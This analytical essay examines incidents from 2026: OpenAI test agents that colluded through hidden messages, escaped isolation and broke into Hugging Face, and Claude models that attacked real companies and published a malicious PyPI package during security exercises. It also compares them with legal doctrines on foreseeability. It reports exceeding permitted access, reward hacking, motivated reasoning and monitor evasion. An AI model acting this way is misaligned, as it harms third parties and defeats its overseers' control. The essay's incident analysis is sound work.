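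The CPUC let Waymo expand. Its staff asked the company in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions and approved the updated safety plan in August, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. The staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on the road. In September, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposed ruling in the wider proceeding, covered permits, airports and other matters but not the stoppages, and left the proceeding open. The DMV later barred Waymo from freeways, but over incidents in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*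 (2026). None of these decisions settles whether Waymo should have foreseen the surge.

Waymo's changes after December dealt mainly with staffing, communication and traffic lights that had lost power. On 4 July 2026, several of its cars got stuck in heavy holiday traffic in San Francisco until their batteries died and they had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The fault was different from December's, but a single cause had again disabled several cars at once, and Waymo had known the date of the celebrations in advance. The mayor then asked the state for tighter rules, and a local member of Congress proposed a federal law on hotlines and on training for emergency crews.

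## OpenAI's test models and Hugging Face, 2026: two earlier alerts

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing before release reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Waymo's failures happened on public streets during paid service, but this one harmed an outside company while the models were still being tested.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI runs it on computers that are meant to be isolated, and switches off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking so that it can measure the most they can do. The models ran as agents, tens of thousands at once, carrying out long tasks without human direction. Most of the agents responsible for the incident were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest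 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Agents also got into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

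### What OpenAI's staff had noticed

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, though the agents were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were using a shared internal service to pass messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

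Press accounts usually mention only these two warnings, but OpenAI describes another. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the same shared service. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that the intruders had administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

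Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers only on 20 July, while following up a new alert about its systems. By then, The Decoder reports, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August.

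### From "unprecedented" to "the benefit of hindsight"

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company stressed how capable the models were and how isolated the test environment had been, and did not mention the warnings of May and June. It published the statement only a day after making the connection, so whoever wrote it may not have known what a research team had seen in May. But readers could not tell from the statement, just as they could not tell from the company's first account of the flattering GPT-4o, whether anyone inside had noticed a problem beforehand.

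OpenAI first disclosed the activity going back to May in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) pointed out that companies usually put such information in a blog post or written report.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that these signals "should have" done so. It added that weaknesses in its handling of early warnings contributed to the incident, which "should never have occurred".

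The change of one word matters because after any failure, one can find something that could have triggered an earlier response. "Should have" implies that the staff had good reason to act at the time, and if they did, nobody needs hindsight to see it. OpenAI kept the phrase about hindsight in both versions, so it is unclear which position it holds.

Journalists mostly took the harsher view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates what OpenAI admitted. The company said only that it could have responded earlier, and an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

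OpenAI changed its explanation again in September. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it wrote that it had at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but now attributed the intrusion to models that, when a task is hard, resort to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want. It had already reported in August that training sometimes rewarded such strategies. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the testing system, copied the original and earned a high score.

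### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Three staff from the groups spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the activity.

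Many early reports said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of contacting one another. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

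The agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. These doubts rarely changed what they did, though a few refused to take part. None tried to alert a human. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people; their concealment was aimed at the scorer.

All this is good evidence of how unusual the attack was, but it doesn't cover the warnings, because the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. The events of May, the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. In the time available, they also had to rely on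 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of the material, and they found that it made mistakes.

Critics have objected to several omissions in OpenAI's report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the report omits the prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap. They found that the instructions clearly told agents to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

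The report also contains none of the employees' reasoning, a more serious omission that Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know what the on-call staff thought was happening, what they feared would happen if they stopped the run, and whether they believed they had the authority to stop it. Fifteen state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, according to CyberScoop.

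The most damaging report came on 29 September, when the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (passage reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The employees are anonymous and have a side in the dispute, but the newspaper saw the messages.

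### Were the warnings lost in noise?

OpenAI's appeal to hindsight is persuasive if the two warnings came among many alerts that led to nothing, but much less so if they were rare and specific. The company does not appear to have published how many alerts its monitoring tool raised in May and June, or how many were false, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the warnings were.

The two alerts were fairly specific, however. The team in May saw agents on the internet, which was against the rules and a problem whether or not it led to anything worse. A flood of false alarms can explain why nobody looks into an alert, but the responders in June investigated theirs and found that something real had caused it.

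Some invented figures show how much an investigation changes the odds. Suppose a tool raises 400 alerts, one of which will lead to $20 million of harm if nobody acts, and stopping a test run costs $200,000. If staff stopped the run at every alert, each stop would prevent an average of only $50,000 of harm:

$20,000,000 ÷ 400 = $50,000

Now suppose the staff investigate first. They clear 380 alerts and find that in the other 20, including the dangerous one, agents really had gone outside their test environment. Stopping the run in each of those 20 cases prevents an average of $1 million of harm:

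$20,000,000 ÷ 20 = $1,000,000

So a company could be right to let its tests continue after most alerts but wrong to do so after one like the 27 June alert.

The on-call staff may have had a better excuse than false alarms. Models in ExploitGym are instructed to break into computers, so a successful test can look much like an attack on a network monitor. The radar operators' superior at Pearl Harbor also had a harmless explanation available when he mistook the incoming aircraft for American bombers. If the staff had seen many hacking tests set off the tool, another one might not have worried them. The alert is also more alarming to anyone who knows what happened in July than it was in June. But the harmless explanation covers only agents attacking the computers assigned to them, not messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated or agents moving through a service shared with other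 projects.

In a later disclosure on 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and testing, including getting past access controls, using exposed credentials and posting unwanted material on other people's websites (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). OpenAI considers the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case, and it found many of the others only by searching its records afterwards. Still, if its models were misbehaving this often, a report of an agent on the internet was more likely to be true, which weakens the defence that staff were used to false alarms.

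Mowshowitz argues that the training records contained further evidence. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings and contacted one another more and more often, and he thinks this was "not that hidden". Hindsight may make these trends seem more obvious than they were, because OpenAI measured them after the attack, using a monitoring system it had improved with what it learned from the attack. The records existed in June, but someone reading them then might not have known what to count.

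The same caution applies to a claim OpenAI makes against itself. The company calculates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that system includes improvements made since July, the version available then might have taken longer or missed the attack. But OpenAI was not running any version on these tests, so it could not have caught the agents this way.

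### Separating the attack from the handling of the warnings

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. There is no sign that anyone predicted that hundreds of agents on separate tasks would organise themselves, or that some would sacrifice their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Even the software's makers did not know about several of the flaws the agents used. Much of this counts as irreducible uncertainty under the five questions.

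The general danger was much easier to foresee. Developers have known for at least a decade that models trained to earn rewards will cheat to get them. OpenAI's blog post cites an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race. By 6 July, agents had found at least two flaws in the shared service. OpenAI had good reason to expect another, even though it could not have known what it would be, just as Watts's commander can expect some radio to fail without knowing which.

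Agents had already misused Hugging Face on 26 May, when they used other people's credentials to create repositories there during unrelated research. OpenAI has found no link to the July attack and may have discovered the earlier episode only while investigating that attack, so the episode was a precedent but perhaps not a warning. "Unprecedented" therefore describes the scale of the attack better than its kind. Axios reports that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, and that Anthropic did so after a review prompted by the attack.

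On each occasion, someone at OpenAI had part of the missing information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. A team had seen messages between the agents in May, and responders had described the message system in June, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage either did not know about the system or did not grasp its importance. The organisation made a planning error, whatever the individuals involved understood. Similarly, at Minab, an analyst's note about the school stayed in a tool that the planners did not use, although staff there had years to pass the information on and OpenAI's staff had weeks.

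The decision of 27 June was probably wrong even given what the staff knew then. OpenAI suspended the same tests for about two days the following week, so a pause was evidently feasible, and nobody outside the company was relying on the results. Putting most of the blame on whoever was on call would be unfair. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must report, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. If those things were unclear in June, the managers who had left them unclear share responsibility for the decision.

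Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse. Several people had time to consider it, and they knew that intruders traced to the test had taken administrator control of a shared service. They repaired the flaws they had found and then ran the same kind of test with the same software. If they had talked to the responders of 27 June, they would have learned about the messages between agents. They might also have asked whether agents had reached the internet before, which the team from May could have answered.

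OpenAI's safeguards depended too heavily on the isolation of the test computers. The company had a sound reason to switch off the filters, which would have hidden how capable the models were. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because watching a model need not lower its score. Cost is a better reason for not monitoring. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, and ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. But a monitor reads each transcript far less thoroughly than an investigator, and OpenAI was already paying for one on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. If The New York Times's account is right, two employees had also told executives about the gap directly, which makes this one of the clearest planning errors in the case.

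OpenAI responded slowly until 20 July and quickly afterwards. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, but OpenAI did not learn of its role for about a week, during which its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network. Once it learned of its role, OpenAI blocked the test the same day, disclosed the incident publicly the next, and had shut down nearly all the related models by 23 July.

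OpenAI's most relevant change covers what staff do when they are unsure. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders would have had to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. Someone must still judge how severe a strange event is before its consequences are known, and OpenAI was still developing the criteria for that judgment when it published the report.

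## Claude's intrusions during security tests, 2026: an assumption nobody checked

OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

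All four happened in exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic had switched off Claude's hacking filters, as OpenAI had for its test. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet.

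Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target. In four runs it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and in the most aggressive run it apparently deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's database.

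An unreleased research model was attacking a target machine that shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then searched for other targets, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but the command to do so did not work, and it tried seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

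### Three explanations in six weeks

In its statement of 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) In its view, the models believed the prompt, "arguably reasonably", and did what the exercise required. But Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, and was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

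The July statement already contained a reason for doubt. It quoted reasoning from early in the run, in which Mythos 5 called publishing the package "NOT okay" if the internet was real. Mythos 5 then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

By 31 August the explanation had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. The second was a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

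On 4 August, between the two statements, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Because the internet access was intentional, a misconfigured exercise can't be the whole explanation for how Mythos 5 behaves.

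On 9 September, in a much longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its first account. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written, and said it had made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. But Anthropic could have published the facts just as quickly and left the cause open. Speed is a good excuse for leaving information out, not for making claims the evidence didn't support.

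### What the reruns showed

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers go back to a chosen point in the record of a run, change something the model has seen, and let it continue. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

Evidence that the target was real mostly did not change what Mythos 5 did. The researchers reran the test from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. In unaltered reruns, it noted about 11 per cent of the time that its target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real network, that rose to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet ended its attempts to publish by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated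 way to publish in 22 per cent of reruns.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which classed 79 per cent of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result was real. A model that trusts its prompt should discount evidence against it, at least for a while. Suppose the prompt makes the odds 999 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each sign of a real network is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three independent signs bring the odds to about even:

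(1 ÷ 999) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

Two more such signs raise the odds that the internet is real to about 100 to 1. So the false prompt can excuse a few early mistakes, but not a conclusion held through hundreds of such signs. The signs were not fully independent, since a very elaborate simulation would produce many of them together. But by then Mythos 5 was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to require.

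Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was real but assumed that the organisers had made it part of the exercise. Adding a record that showed the target was an established business made almost no difference. When the researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 touched the real site fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

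Resampling also undermined the encouraging part of the July account. In reruns from the moment the research model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 130 actions. But if its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

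The assessment acknowledges weaknesses in the method. An altered record does not perfectly reproduce the original exercise, and a model restarted in the middle of an attack may continue it out of what Anthropic calls momentum. AI models also graded most of the results. Comparisons between altered and unaltered reruns are the most reliable part, because a grader's errors should affect both. Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5 for signs that it doubted its own statements, and found some, but treats them as weak evidence.

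To see how readily the behaviour recurs, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent.

These rates do not predict how the models behave in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users create similar conditions. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, this time correctly, that at least part of its situation was fake. The large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is probably more informative than any single rate.

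### The open connection

The incidents have three elements to judge separately: the open connection, Anthropic's failure to notice the intrusions, and the models' conduct.

According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew that the exercises could reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between them. A tester could have found out by trying to open a public website from each machine in the exercise. Testing only the machine Claude started on would not have been enough, since in at least two incidents the route to the internet went through other machines. Even testing every machine would probably have taken a few hours at most for each exercise, and the runs in question lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each.

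Anthropic did not specify in its statements what each company thought the other had done. Each probably took the isolation for granted, much as the army and navy commanders in Hawaii relied on each other's precautions in 1941. This mistake is easier to make when two organisations work together, because each can see that the other is competent and assume it has checked. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which ensures that at least one company checks.

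The January run had already got out by the route the research model later used, but no one noticed. If staff had found and closed that route then, the research model would probably not have reached the internet.

Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the exercise. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it included no instruction to stay off the internet and no list of the systems Claude was allowed to attack. Adding these would have taken almost no effort. In July, Anthropic thought that clear limits would probably have kept Claude from going online.

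The reruns make that less certain. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a long run might also have lost its effect, though it might have prevented the first step outside that scope.

A working way to give up could have helped more. When researchers offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop on its own.

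Anthropic halted all its security tests on 23 July, the same day it first saw signs of internet access, and later required its partners to verify the isolation before every test. The open connection was still a planning error because, although nobody appears to have known about it, it was easy to find and there was no reliable safeguard if the isolation failed.

### The unread transcripts

The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months and the April one for about three, although Anthropic had the records of both. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

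Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved an intrusion. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a sample of 10 per cent about a 47 per cent chance. Searching every run for contact with public internet addresses would have been better, and it does not require anyone to judge the model's behaviour. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts this way and had Claude examine the 9.2 million the search picked out. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

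That search may have been expensive, but the smaller one in July found three incidents in a day. Nobody ran it earlier, apparently because nobody thought the models could get out.

METR had given Anthropic some reason to question the assumption. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report on Opus 4.6 and suspected that similar misbehaviour might have gone undetected. In May, another METR report, which included information from Anthropic, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder notes that some of the agents had escaped from their test environments.

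Because nobody had read the January transcript, METR's March review may also have been more reassuring than it should have been. METR rated the risk of a catastrophe involving Opus 4.6 as very low, and was more confident because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version had broken into a third party's system during a test. METR's statement about public use could still be accurate, but anyone who had read the transcript would have been less reassured by it.

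Reviewing every transcript might not have caught everything. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it treated the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's written reasoning. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic's staff also relied on Mythos 5's description of its situation in July. A simple check for internet traffic would not have depended on what the model wrote.

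The July review also had a gap. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI-assisted search behind it missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. These included the January incident, which staff found only because they were preparing material for an outside investigation by METR.

Nobody else was likely to report the intrusions. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, reports that an outsider correctly identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded, but apparently in early August, after Anthropic had disclosed the incident.

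This failure is therefore mostly a planning error. The number of transcripts is a reasonable excuse for not reading them all closely, but not for skipping a basic search of the riskiest tests.

### What nobody could predict about the models

Anthropic has a stronger case for claiming uncertainty about the models' conduct, but the case is incomplete because its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, had described milder forms of both faults. Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

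Tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Such a test is obvious in hindsight, but beforehand it was one of a great many possible tests. Staff who believed the exercises were sealed also had little reason to ask what Claude would do if it reached the real internet during one.

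The impossible task was easier to foresee. Anthropic had found that training tasks a model can solve only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks. Broken tasks were common, so it made sense to test how a model behaves when given one. In at least three of the four incidents, Claude went outside the exercise after failing to get what it needed from its assigned target.

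Anthropic looked for a root cause in the training and did not find one. Mild forms of the biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently. Much of the training takes place in simulations, which may have contributed. A model that is usually right to conclude that a website is fake may lean towards that conclusion whenever it is unsure.

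One decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic trained two versions. The first version's training included some early tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. The second version's training left these tasks out and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

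OpenAI had also favoured the more appealing model when it released the flattering GPT-4o, but Anthropic had weaker warning signs. The drop in test results was no larger than the differences Anthropic had seen between training runs, and it had some evidence, also weak, that the tasks made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has expanded the set of tasks since its original decision, so the experiment does not show how much the early tasks would have helped. The decision looks defensible, although it turned out badly.

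The severity of Mythos 5's conduct and the reason for it therefore seem to have been genuinely uncertain. But Claude was already known to behave recklessly sometimes to finish a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to "a model deciding to break out". That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but it does not explain what they did there.

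Uncertainty about how the models would behave also makes the open connection harder to excuse. Companies test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do, as Anthropic's July statement points out. When nobody can predict a model's behavior, it is more important to check that it cannot reach anyone outside the test.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much wider access than OpenAI gave the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

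METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic since the agreement, but neither is the incident investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much better access but dealt with AI that speeds up AI research.

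For now, most of the evidence about why the models acted as they did comes from Anthropic, which built them. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check some of its analysis, but not what Anthropic and Irregular each believed the other had done to seal the exercises. METR may be able to find out from Anthropic's staff, but it would also need Irregular's account.

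## Courts, reporting rules and outside investigators

Commanders and manufacturers cited uncertainty to excuse failures long before AI developers did, and courts have had to decide when to accept that excuse. The courts' rulings do not match the five questions exactly, because a court must also decide whether to punish someone or award damages. Most failures never reach a court, so the public depends on what companies choose to explain, what the law requires them to report, and what outsiders can find out.

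### What a commander knew and what he should have found out

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic had to bring a German army out of Finland, which had just made peace with the Soviet Union. Some of the troops had to fight their way about 1,000 kilometres over very poor roads to reach Norway. In October, Germany recalled the four best divisions, which cut the army's strength by about half. Rendulic expected Soviet forces to follow by land and perhaps to come ashore behind him. His men therefore removed most of the people of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and destroyed its houses, ports, bridges and roads. The Soviets did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

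An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in the Hostages Trial and gave judgment in 1948. Long extracts appear in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). The judges accepted that, in retrospect, one could well conclude that the destruction had been unnecessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic had little information about Soviet intentions, and extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The tribunal convicted him of other charges but acquitted him of this one because he could honestly have believed that the destruction was urgently necessary. Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic rule.

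The rule guards against hindsight bias, and the judges relied on more than Rendulic's word for what he had believed. They noted that gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in Finnmark, which showed that his troops had prepared for an attack. An investigator can likewise check whether a developer's actions fit what it says it believed. Anthropic switched off Claude's hacking filters and left most of the transcripts unread, as one would expect of a company that believed its exercises were sealed.

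Sincerity is a low standard, however, and the tribunal did not apply it to every kind of ignorance. Some defendants governed occupied territory and said they had been unaware of atrocities there. The judges replied that such a commander can demand full reports, and that if he fails to obtain them, he "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". Leaving the reports unread was not a defence either. The judges held Wilhelm List, who had commanded in south-eastern Europe, responsible partly because reports addressed to him described the unlawful killing of thousands of people.

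The tribunal thus excused generals for honest mistakes about the enemy but not for ignorance of what their own side was doing. Hale's definition of the fog of war had covered both. The distinction counts against AI developers, because the facts they missed have usually been in their own files. The comparison is limited, though, since the judges were dealing with mass murder and with generals who had authority over a whole territory. The tribunal was more willing to excuse a commander for emergencies that arose in his absence.

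Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2021)). Negotiators chose "feasible" as a compromise between military and humanitarian concerns. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, and that commanders have to rely on the information reasonably available to them. Britain's reading is stricter than the Rendulic rule, because it includes information that was reasonably available to a commander who never looked at it.

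In the Minab case, a planner who sincerely believed that the school was part of the naval base would have a good defence under the Rendulic rule. Article 57 would also require asking whether checking a recent image was feasible, and why officials reportedly bypassed the alerts. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, but the duty to take feasible precautions is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined a treaty.

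A failure to verify can break this law without anyone committing a crime, since war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. For example, in 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets, but it advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, and against prosecuting senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. This may be the right result in criminal law, since people should not be imprisoned for trusting a database, but it means that nobody answers for the organisation's planning error.

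### Infected blood that nobody could detect

Product liability depends much less on what anyone believed. Under a 1985 European directive, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. One exception, the development risks defence, closely resembles the AI developers' argument. The manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

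*A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a judgment of the Queen's Bench Division of the English High Court, is a leading case on this defence. It concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products, the first in March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period scientists had not identified the virus or had no test for it, so nobody could tell which bags were infected. The blood authorities could not stop supplying blood because hospitals needed it.

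Mr Justice Burton rejected the authorities' first argument, that the blood was not defective because the public could expect them to take all reasonable precautions but not to do the impossible. He held that patients expected clean blood and had not been warned otherwise, and that whether the authorities could have avoided the infection was irrelevant.

The authorities then invoked the development risks defence, arguing that they could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag. Burton replied that the defence depends on whether that kind of defect was known, and that a producer who knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk". A product with an occasional, undetectable fault could still qualify, but only until that kind of fault became known.

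Knowledge counts once it is accessible, even if the producer does not have it. Burton followed an earlier European case in making an exception for research that is inaccessible in practice. The standard example is a paper published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

Other courts have disagreed. Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar conclusion about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a crack no inspection could have found, since exploding bottles were a familiar danger. But a court in Amsterdam accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no practical screening test could yet have detected the virus so soon after the donor's infection. An Australian court did the same for oysters that carried hepatitis A, under a slightly different law. In two later cases about artificial hips, in 2016 and 2018, English judges doubted that courts should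 always ignore whether a manufacturer could have avoided the defect.

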